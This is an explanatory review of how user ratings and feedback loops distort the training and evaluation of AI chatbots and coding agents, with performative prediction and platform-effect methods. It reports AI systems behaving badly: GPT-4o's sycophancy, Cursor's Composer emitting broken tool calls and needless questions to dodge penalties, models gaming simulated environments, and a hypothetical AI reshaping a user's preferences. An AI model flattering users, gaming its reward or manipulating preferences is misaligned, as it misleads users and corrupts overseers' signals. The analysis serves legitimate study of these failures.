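OpenAI has established that it added the thumbs reward, that its tests gave favourable results despite the problem, and that the finished model was sycophantic, but not how much the thumbs reward contributed. It described its explanation as an "early assessment", and neither of its two accounts compares the update with the same update trained without that reward. OpenAI also suspected the chatbot's memory of past conversations, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

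The accounts also do not show which kind of flaw was responsible. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which suggests that the flaw lies in approval itself. The polite-ending bias that Nie and colleagues found would also push a model towards agreeable answers, but through the timing of the ratings. OpenAI could have distinguished between the two by asking a random sample of users to rate frank and flattering answers to the same questions, away from the end of a conversation.

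Both accounts appeared within a week of the rollback, so they mostly describe plans. OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI did not say in either account whether it would keep using thumbs ratings as a reward.

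In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of the two, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help less than it seems, because simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest that a flattering chatbot can look good on long-term measures too. Choosing answers only for how likely the user was to agree with them achieved 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that the full mix of 26 behaviours did. Choosing answers directly for predicted return visits achieved less than half the gain, since a single answer has little visible effect on whether someone comes back days later. When answers were chosen for agreement and other signs of a warm relationship, the simulated users also wrote shorter messages, and signs of distress fell because they disclosed less. The simulations covered only users of a mental health service,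 and a second model estimated whether they would return.

### Approval when everyone answers the question

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports an experiment that asked every participant for a rating, so differences in how often people use feedback buttons cannot explain its results. In the experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain separately tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

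The accurate version ended that test with 81.9% of its answers right, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Yet people rated it lowest, with an average satisfaction of 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also trusted it less and found it less respectful. Ratings of the other three versions, one ordinary and two sycophantic, did not differ significantly. A developer with only these ratings would have marked down the most reliable version.

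This is good evidence of a flaw in approval as a training signal, but it does not show that people prefer falsehoods. The policy questions had no right answers, and the instructions changed the model's manner as well as its willingness to disagree. Participants may have disliked the way the model disagreed rather than the disagreement itself, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two explanations. If the manner was the problem, a developer could improve the tone and keep the accuracy.

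In a Microsoft Research experiment published in October 2026, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the interface (*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*). They asked 297 people to write two work documents each with help from GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. For the first document, a random half had extra panels beside the chat, with questions about who the reader was and what the document should achieve, followed by choices about its structure and the points to cover. The other half had an ordinary chat window and a document.

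| First document | Ordinary interface | With panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 16.4 minutes | 27.8 minutes |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Quality (1 to 4), adjusted difference | baseline | +0.09 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1 to 5), adjusted difference | baseline | −0.34 |

The panels slightly improved the documents but made the ratings clearly worse. The quality scores come from a language model that saw the text without headings or other formatting. Human raters, who read 107 of the documents as written, found a larger improvement, 0.44 points, but the group with panels used more headings, which may have influenced the raters. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

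Someone who spends 11 extra minutes on a document that is a tenth of a point better may reasonably feel that the AI helped less and rate it lower. But a rating given at the end of the task could not include the panels' later benefits. On the second document, when nobody had panels, the people who had used them earlier wrote slightly better (by 0.07 points) in about the same time. In a survey three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first document, compared with 46% of the others, although only about half the participants returned for it.

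A developer that took these ratings as a measure of the model would conclude that GPT-5.3 had got worse. The model had not changed, so this is a platform effect. Repairing the log would not remove it, because the interface changed people's experience and they reported that experience honestly. In the earlier classroom experiment, a more demanding interface, which required students to justify each accepted suggestion, also improved their work while making the recorded feedback look worse.

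### Cursor's Composer and the discarded failures

Flattery seems less likely to win a coding assistant good feedback, because the user can run the code. Cursor already trained its completion model, Tab, on users' reactions, and now uses the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version and turns those responses into rewards. The company uses the rewards to update the model, checks it on fixed tests and releases it, sometimes several times a day.

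In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The model also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards.

The first involved *tool calls*, the structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarding these examples looks sensible because a malformed request seems to carry little information about the quality of the work.

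Cursor has not published its reward values, so suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected reward for an honest attempt is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

This is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A discarded example adds nothing to training, so it works like a reward of 0.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
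|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

On a task with a 20% chance of success, the broken call is the better choice under the original rule. Training can increase the share of broken calls without rewarding them directly, because each failed attempt makes further attempts on such tasks less likely and nothing makes broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. With the values above, attempting the task is then better than making a broken call whenever there is any chance of success.

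Discarding the examples with broken calls would also have improved the developer's statistics. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on 60 tasks and a 20% chance on 40 others. If it attempts all 100, it completes 62 on average, and the logged success rate is 62%. If it breaks its calls on the 40 hard tasks, it completes only 54, but the log contains just the 60 easy tasks, so the logged success rate is 90%. The flaw is entirely in the product, because no user approved of a broken call and the filter removed the evidence that the calls had failed.

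The second problem, too many clarifying questions, was harder to fix because asking was sometimes right. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, so it could not simply penalise them all. But the reward function never made asking the worse choice, however often the model did it, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed because it was tracking that share. It then changed the reward function until the share stabilised, though it has not said exactly how.

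The share of edits that users keep might not have shown this, and might even have improved, for the same reason that the acceptance rate for code completions can mislead. Cursor also measured how often the model made edits at all, and that number moved in the opposite direction.

Meta's chatbots and Cursor's agent also had opposite problems with clarifying questions. Meta's signals discouraged them because people gave heart and thumb reactions to later messages, while Cursor's encouraged them because asking one could not lead to a penalty. The rules for turning behaviour into rewards explain both problems more easily than people's opinions of questions do.

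Cursor has since worked on locating errors more precisely. According to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, the company gives Composer 2.5 targeted text feedback because one bad step, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, can be hard to identify when a reward arrives only after hundreds of steps.

### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be nothing to show that the score is wrong. Real users want their work done and are "less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat is in effect a bug report.

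Simulated users never behave quite like real ones, and a model can exploit the difference. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes detect that it is in an artificial environment, and then tries tricks to raise its reward. Training on real use removes that opportunity. Cursor still uses simulation, however. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes large-scale training that imitates the real product as closely as possible.

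Cursor's two examples count against the stronger claim. Users who received a broken tool call or an unnecessary question may well have been annoyed, but their annoyance did not lower the reward. Cursor's staff caught the fall in editing on a chart they were watching. Users can correct a model only through the reactions that the developer records and counts against it. Jackson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, which it did not do in either example.

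The argument is also weaker for chatbots than for code. A programmer will notice when a program crashes, but someone who receives flattering advice may never find out that anything is wrong, and may press thumbs-up. Real users favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test and gave more hearts to Meta's most heavily trained version. Feedback did help OpenAI recognise its mistake within days of the full launch, which partly supports Cursor. OpenAI hasn't said what kind of feedback it was, but the thumbs ratings and usage data from its small test had not been enough to reveal it.

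Even in programming, some failures take time to appear. Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If a hidden bug surfaces two weeks later, Cursor may have released as many as 67 newer versions by then, each trained partly on signals that counted similar edits as successes. Cursor expects that as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often but will judge a finished result.

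## Users and prompts that change with the product

People who use a chatbot every day learn what it can do, bring it different tasks and may come to share some of its views, as participants in the writing-assistant experiments did. If the developer asks for their ratings a year later, its own product will have changed the people giving them. This differs from the effect of a badly placed button, which can distort ratings even if users never change.

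### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that forecasts light traffic on a road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

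Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that appear once a developer has deployed the model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on those data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over examples *z* drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's error on example *z*. The formula contains θ twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the behaviour it predicts.

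Each time a developer retrains, it chooses the model with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model produced. If this is the model already in use, that model is *performatively stable*. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average error on the data that it would itself produce.

In a made-up example, a company can offer a flattering or a frank chatbot, and each version attracts and shapes its own users.

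| Version in use | Its users who like flattering answers | Its users who like frank answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 70% | 50% |
| Frank | 60% | 90% |

If the company starts with the flattering version, that version satisfies 70% of its users, while the frank one would satisfy only 50% of them, so every round of retraining confirms the choice. Had the company started with the frank version, it would have attracted different users and satisfied 90% of them, but few of those people appear in the company's data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce cannot show that a better model exists. Steady approval shows that the chatbot suits its present users, but it may suit them because it has shaped them.

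The optimal model can be worse for users than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same mathematics fits a simple recommender. Suppose one group of users would click on sports videos 60% of the time if left alone, and an equally large group 40% of the time. Each prediction pulls behaviour towards itself, so for every 10 points by which the recommender predicts above 50%, the click rate rises by 3. With μ = 0.1 for the group's natural distance from 50% and ε = 0.3 for the strength of the pull, the two models predict these distances from 50%:

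stable: μ / (1 − ε) = 0.143

optimal: μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.25

Retraining moves the prediction for the first group from 60% to 63%, then 63.9%, until it settles at 64.3%, which is also how often the group now clicks. The autocomplete loop settles at *u* / (1 − *k*) in the same way. The optimal model predicts 75%, although the group then clicks only 67.5% of the time. Overpredicting is optimal because it makes people more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.230 to 0.225. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning.

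The more strongly a model influences people, the further the stable model can be from the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the influence is weak enough and the error function has a suitable shape, retraining converges to a stable model close to the optimal one. With somewhat stronger influence, retraining can still converge, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases where it converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The proofs also require the error function to have a single lowest point, and the error functions of large language models don't.

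Later work has made stability easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods becomes stable however people respond to the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to reach stability with few releases, since a release often costs far more than collecting data. These results are useful to a developer that wants to retrain less often. But if a method becomes stable whatever users do, its stability isn't evidence that it serves them well.

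The basic theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. But people remember how they used earlier models. Someone who learned to write long, detailed prompts for last year's chatbot will keep writing them this year, so redeploying an old model would not bring back its users' old behavior.

### Which version of the user should judge

If an AI can change what people want, the developer has to decide whose approval counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The assistant must go against either her earlier instruction or her present request. The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind, for instance by soothing her worries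 about her health because it had learned that this pleased her more than encouraging good habits.

In their second example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 points by his present standards, but it makes him a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. Over three or more steps, an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step will always show them. Bob then sincerely approves, and if the developer retrains its reward model on his new ratings, the AI will appear to be doing well.

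The same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise until they get fit, and most people would welcome that influence. So we can't tell from Bob's scores whether the influence on him was good. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose wishes an AI should serve, and find a serious drawback in each.

| Whose wishes count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
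| The user's at the end | Rewards any influence that users end up approving of |
| The user's at the start | Can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Those the user would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better wishes |
| The user's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| The user's at this moment, ignoring later effects | Allows quick tricks such as clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
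| One set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| Those of every possible version of the user, none of whom may lose out | Often allows only inaction |

The first two rules are closest to current practice. Recommenders usually count engagement as it happens, while developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of finished answers. The second rule gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate, because the opinions people held beforehand don't count.

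Judging by earlier wishes can also go wrong, although it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Judging an AI by the wishes people would have had without it partly avoids both problems. But nobody can observe those wishes in someone who has already used the product. This approach also works poorly for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, because people use them in order to change.

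Carroll and colleagues also examine how far ahead an AI should plan, which bears on OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Planning further ahead discourages tactics that users later resent, and YouTube explored it partly to reduce clickbait. But it also lets an AI benefit from influencing users slowly, as in Bob's case, where showing conspiracy theories starts to benefit the AI only at the third step.

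These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would in a real product. The rules fail even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows exactly what people want and how their wishes change, so better measurement would not remove the need to choose.

### When users and an AI learn from each other

Influence can also spread between users through the AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every user adds a new, noisy measurement to their earlier ones and combines the result with the AI's latest estimate. The AI, in turn, combines the estimates of all its users.

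Users and the AI each mistakenly treat the other's estimates as independent evidence. The AI's estimate already contains the users' views, and the users' estimates contain the AI's earlier answers, so both count the same evidence repeatedly.

Let *N* be the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. If the AI starts with one unit of confidence, each user adopts λ₂ units of it. The AI then takes back a share λ₁ from each of the *N* − 1 users, so the amount that returns is

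(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is more than 1, the group becomes more confident with every cycle, even without new evidence. With 100 users, *N* is 101, and if both weights are equal, the threshold for each is 0.1.

| Each weight | Confidence returned per cycle | Left from one unit after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 45 |

Each new measurement adds a fixed amount of real evidence, while the repeated confidence multiplies. Above the threshold, that confidence eventually outweighs the measurements, and the estimates settle near whatever values the early ones happened to give. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging on the true value, but is certain to converge on it if it is at or below the threshold.

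"False" here means only that the final estimate is not exactly right. The early measurements are noisy but unbiased, so the estimate could be very close to the truth, and the theorem does not quantify the error.

The threshold may also be harder to cross than it seems. With a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI averaged its 100 users' opinions, giving each a weight of 0.01, the formula would reduce to λ₂, and the group would lock in only if users trusted the AI more than themselves.

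More accurate fact-checking would bring the model's final estimate closer to the truth, but it would not move the threshold, because the formula has no term for the quality of the evidence. Users in the model already receive new evidence at every step, and they lock in anyway.

Checks would break the loop if they made people trust the AI less. If users caught it in errors and cut the weight they gave it from 0.11 to 0.08, the amount returned would fall from 1.21 to 0.88, and new evidence would gradually outweigh the loop's effect. Qiu and colleagues extend their proof to changing trust, but only if it changes slowly and stays above the threshold. They leave open how fact-checking, or knowledge an AI gets from sources other than people, would affect the loop. Users who realised the AI had learned from people like them could also discount its views, which would reduce the double counting.

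Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that read all their opinions and reported a summary back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the average opinion on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

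The simulation shows that a group can lose its diversity through such a loop, but it is a weak test of the theorem because the simulated people received no new evidence from outside. Simple averaging would have left a balanced group near 0.5, so the move to 0.9 suggests that the language model's biases, or the way it summarised opinions, helped push the group to one side.

### Prompts that drift

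There is better evidence that people's requests change over time. It comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models on a free website. Qiu and colleagues used the same collection to look for falls in diversity after model updates. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted the opening English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 by date and divided them into 12 equal parts. They compared earlier prompts with later ones using MAUVE, which measures the similarity between two sets of texts on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen sets scored 0.96 on average, while sets from different periods scored 0.54.

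Seegmiller and Preum then fine-tuned three open models on older prompts and the answers OpenAI's models had given to them. They compared these with models whose training data ran through the test period, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. The models with older data lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied the rest, and they tended to do worse as the gap between their training data and the test period grew. The disadvantage is modest, but the newer training sets also included prompts from the earlier months, which would make the two groups of models more alike.

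The similarity score is a poor guide to how much a shift matters. Groups of users who differed in when they joined and how often they wrote had more similar prompts, with a score of 0.61. Yet models trained on one group and tested on another lost 87% of comparisons with models trained on the test group.

Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of prompts and found that later ones tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. Users may have learned to ask for more, but each period mixes old users with newcomers, so the difference could also come from who was writing. Some of the "users" were probably software. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 WildChat conversations that shared their opening words with many others, mostly from applications that seemed to be using the site as a free service. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but prompts that filled the same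 template with different details would have remained.

Whatever the cause, such drift can make an unchanged model look worse. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of simple requests well and 60% of complex ones. If complex requests rise from 20% to 50% of the total, the chatbot's share of good answers falls from 84% to 75%. Users may have brought harder tasks because the chatbot handled the easy ones so well.

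### Reward models that go out of date

Meta's work on AI characters shows how quickly a reward model can lose accuracy on new conversations. Nie and colleagues trained their main reward model on annotators' choices between two answers. In the interactive version of the task, annotators chatted with a character and chose an answer at each turn. Meta added new batches of choices over time and tested each version of the reward model on every batch. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

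| Reward model's latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The reward models scored 50% to 55% on batches newer than their training data. When annotators instead judged the last answer in a finished conversation, the models scored 56% to 62% on later batches.

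User adaptation does not explain this pattern well. The judges were trained annotators, not ordinary users. If people's tastes had changed slowly, accuracy should have fallen gradually, but the September model was already close to chance on the October batch, less than four weeks later, and did no worse on the December batch. The annotators' preferences did not reverse either, since training on later batches did not make the reward models worse on the September batch.

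Several other changes could explain the drop. The answers came from a changing pool of chatbots, so each batch may have required different distinctions. Meta revised some of the questions it asked annotators and introduced image generation, but kept its main guidelines consistent. It also filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji use, which removed easy clues. If turns from the same conversation appeared in both training and test data, the scores on familiar batches would be too high, and the drop would look larger than it was.

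Disagreement among annotators also adds noise. In a separate test with one opinion per pair, trained reward models scored about 59% to 62%, hardly better than untrained ones at 59%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to between 71% and 73%. Noise may make a reward model seem less accurate than it is, but it would lower the scores on familiar batches too, so it cannot explain the whole gap.

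Fresh prompts also mattered when Meta trained the chatbot itself. It trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from older versions. In an A/B test, the first copy scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement, which measures how much people used the chatbot if they used it at all. A prompt here includes the conversation so far, about half of which the chatbot wrote, so a new version changes the prompts immediately even if its users stay the same.

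Adding each new batch to the training data restored the reward model's accuracy on that batch. But updating the model with recent users' ratings also shifts the oversight standard as the users change. A developer can keep the original standard by freezing the model, but it may then judge new conversations little better than chance.

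## Finding the effect of a product change in past data

Users tend to change gradually, while a company moves a button or replaces a model on a particular day, so a developer can look for the effect of a product change in records it already has. If a signal followed a steady trend for months and broke from it on the day of a release, the release is a likely cause.

### Jumps and kinks

*Regression discontinuity* estimates a sudden change in level. In its simplest form, an analyst fits one straight line to the data before the change and another to the data after it:

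*Y*(*t*) = β0 + β1(*t* − *c*) + β2*D* + β3(*t* − *c*)*D* + ε

Here *Y*(*t*) is the signal on day *t*, *c* is the date of the change, *D* is 0 before that date and 1 from then on, and ε is the error. The estimated effect is β2, the gap between the two lines at date *c*. If the line before a chatbot's change ends at 57% positive ratings and the line after it starts at 77%, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points.

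A *regression kink* is a change in slope, which β3 measures. Ganong and Jäger (2017), in *A Permutation Test for the Regression Kink Design*, explain the method with unemployment benefits, which in many systems rise with a person's earlier income up to a cap. If higher benefits keep people out of work for longer, the line relating income to time out of work should bend at the cap. The estimated effect is

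(slope of *Y* after *c* − slope of *Y* before *c*) / (slope of *B* after *c* − slope of *B* before *c*)

where *B* is the benefit, *Y* is the time out of work, and *c* is the income at which the cap begins. When a company switches models overnight, nothing corresponds to the gradually rising benefit. The analyst then uses only the top half of the formula and tests whether the signal's trend turned at the switch.

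Both designs assume that nothing else changed at *c*, so that without the product change the signal would have continued smoothly past *c*. This is a stronger assumption for dates than for incomes. People just above and just below an income cap live through the same holidays, news and outages, but anything else that began on the release date affects only the data after it. The release date also has to be unrelated to the signal's recent ups and downs. If a developer releases a fix because ratings were unusually low that week, the ratings will probably recover anyway, and the fix will seem to have worked.

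Kinks are especially easy to find by mistake, because a smooth curve can look like two straight lines. Ganong and Jäger simulated data from a smooth curve and from two straight lines that met at a kink. The plots looked the same by eye. A standard method estimated a slope change of −0.016 for both, more than ten times the standard error.

Suppose a chatbot's share of positive ratings in week *t* is 60 + 0.5*t* − 0.01*t*² percent, so it rises more and more slowly, with no sudden change in week 0. A line fitted to the ten weeks before week 0 has a slope of 0.6 points a week, and a line fitted to the ten weeks after has a slope of 0.4. A developer that released a model in week 0 could wrongly conclude that the model had slowed the improvement by a third. Halving the window would halve this false change in slope, but would leave fewer days of data for estimating the slopes.

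### The rise in Netflix ratings

Netflix once released more than 100 million dated film ratings for a public competition to improve its recommender. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, noticed that the mean rating rose abruptly in early 2004, from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. He considered three explanations:

- Netflix had become better at matching people with films they would like.
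- Netflix had changed the labels on its stars, for example from "superb movie" to "loved it" for five stars, which would make five stars easier to give.
- Newer customers had less refined tastes and gave higher ratings.

Koren rejected the last explanation because people who had rated films before 2003 also began to give higher ratings. To compare the other two, he split each predicted rating into two parts. The baseline reflects how generously the user rates and how highly people rate the film in general, and the rest reflects how well the film suits that user's tastes. The second part rose steadily from early 2004, which is evidence of better matching. But the baseline also jumped once at about the same time, which better matching doesn't explain. New labels could explain the jump, although Koren had no record of such a change.

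Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, dated the jump to about 12 March 2004. They found no public record of a change to the site then, and Netflix did not respond when they asked. They estimated the jump by fitting flexible curves instead of straight lines. The estimate depends slightly on the *bandwidth*, which sets how quickly data lose influence with distance from the date. Bandwidths from 25 to 100 gave jumps between 0.118 and 0.126 stars.

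This is well below the 0.2 stars or more that Koren's figures imply, probably because a comparison of average ratings before and after early 2004 includes some of the gradual improvement in matching, while a discontinuity estimate includes only the jump at that date. If ratings jumped by 0.12 stars and then rose by 0.01 a month, they would be 0.2 stars above their original level after eight months. Koren's figures are also rounded, and Malik and Pfeffer put the earlier mean nearer 3.44.

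Malik and Pfeffer describe the jump as about 3%, meaning 3% of the distance between one star and five. It is about 3.5% of the earlier mean.

They also tried every other day as the cut-off and found a break only on 10, 11 and 13 March, right beside the chosen date. This is good evidence that the jump was real. Its size is less certain, because they picked the date by looking for a jump in the same data. They also left out the results for narrower and wider bandwidths, which had shown breaks on many other dates.

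Someone who did not know about the jump could wrongly conclude that older films were better. Koren found that films received higher ratings as they got older, and part of this rise was in the baseline. But a film's later ratings were also more likely to date from after the jump in early 2004. When Koren kept only ratings given at least 1,500 days after a film's first rating, all of which came after the jump, the baseline no longer rose with age.

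### Friend suggestions on Facebook

Facebook's "People You May Know", which suggests possible friends, is a clearer case because the launch date is known. Malik and Pfeffer studied friendships in the site's New Orleans network around 26 March 2008, using data on about half of the network's users. Before the launch, people formed an average of 314 new ties a day.

| Bandwidth | Extra ties per day | Increase over 314 |
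|---|---|---|
| 25 | 319 | 102% |
| 50 | 278 | 89% |
| 75 | 228 | 73% |
| 100 | 201 | 64% |

Malik and Pfeffer summarise this as nearly doubling the rate, which fits the narrower bandwidths better than the wider ones.

The feature also affected which friendships formed. A new tie creates a triangle for each friend the two people already share. The average number of triangles per new tie rose from 6.03 to 9.88, or about 64%. A researcher who didn't know about the feature might have concluded that people in New Orleans had become more sociable and their social circles more close-knit.

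Some of the increase may have been temporary. Malik and Pfeffer cite an analysis by Zignani and colleagues in which 60% of the added ties were between people who could have become friends on the site more than six months earlier. Once users had added these acquaintances, the feature may have produced fewer ties. A discontinuity estimate can't show such a decline because it describes the effect only around the launch.

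### Behaviour that keeps adapting

An effect can also grow after the launch, as it did at Twitter. On 7 November 2017, Twitter raised its limit from 140 characters to 280 in most languages. It had chosen the new limit by studying tweets written under the old one. Tweet lengths mostly followed a smooth curve, with an excess just below 140 characters where people had shortened longer tweets to fit. Twitter used this excess to estimate how many tweets the limit affected.

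Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change*, reproduced the method and applied it to a 1% sample of tweets from January 2017 to October 2019.

| | Website | Mobile apps |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets squeezed to fit 140 characters, before the change | 18.35% | 9.06% |
| Tweets longer than 140 characters, after the change | 24.81% | 10.88% |
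| Tweets squeezed to fit 280 characters, after the change | 6.88% | 2.55% |

In the first weeks, the share of long tweets closely matched the estimate. It then rose gradually on the website and levelled off after about six months. An analyst who looked only at the days around the change would have found a jump of about 18 percentage points on the website and missed the later growth.

People also began shortening tweets to fit the new limit, which changed the data that Twitter would have used to judge the limit. Before the change, Twitter's method implied that 95% of tweets from the website would fit within 275 characters. The same method gave 342 characters when applied to tweets written after the change.

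The same could happen when a chatbot's developer adds a rating button. If users take six months to get used to the button, a baseline measured in the first week will be wrong by the end of the year. But if the developer waits six months to measure it, many other things will have changed, so the difference will be harder to attribute to the button.

A comparison group can help with this problem. Twitter kept the old limit for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and Gligorić and colleagues compared these languages with the 20 others they studied. Their method, *difference in differences*, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one:

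effect = (after − before, affected languages) − (after − before, unaffected languages)

The comparison uses the logarithm of average tweet length, so the result is a percentage. Between 2017 and 2019, tweets in the affected languages became 6.2% longer relative to tweets in the other languages. Attributing this difference to the new limit assumes that lengths would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups. A new way of counting characters also let some mixed-script tweets in the comparison group exceed 140 characters, which would make the estimate slightly too low.

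### Model switches in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues used the kink design on chatbot conversations to look for the feedback loop in their lock-in theorem. Their WildChat data covered 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year. They tested three dates when the site switched to a newer version of an OpenAI model, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. They expected the diversity of users' messages to turn downwards after a switch if each version had learned from recent users and passed those users' ideas on to others.

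To measure diversity, they had language models extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change", and sorted these into a tree with related concepts on the same branch. The measure is

*D* = 1 − log(average of *T* / *T*(*u*, *v*)) / log *T*

Here *T* is the number of concepts in the tree, and *T*(*u*, *v*) is the number on the smallest branch that contains both *u* and *v*. The average is over random pairs of concepts from users' messages. *D* ranges from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when no pair shares a branch smaller than the whole tree. In a tree of a million concepts, *D* is 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair has 1,000 concepts.

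Repetition strongly affects this measure because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm. In the same tree, if 99% of pairs were completely unrelated and 1% were identical, *D* would be only 0.33. A few programs sending the same request many times could therefore change *D* considerably. The main analysis excluded messages that seemed to follow a template and kept only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

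On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches, and each change was statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues repeated the tests with five other combinations of measure and data. All five also showed a significant fall at the first GPT-3.5 switch, but only one did at the second, where another showed a nonsignificant rise.

The trends over the whole year were also mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5, while the diversity of all concepts fell for both.

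Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and tested whether a user's diversity was lower after more model switches, adjusting for time, language and other differences. This tests for lasting drops in level, not for a change in slope. The estimated effect was a fall in all six versions of the analysis, but it was significant in only two, and not for the main measure (*p* = 0.07). The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the switches had no effect.

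### Learning from users or a different model

Even a clear break in the data when the model is switched would not show that the new model had learned from users. The new version may also write longer answers, refuse different requests or handle some tasks better, and any of these could change what people write next. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why diversity fell.

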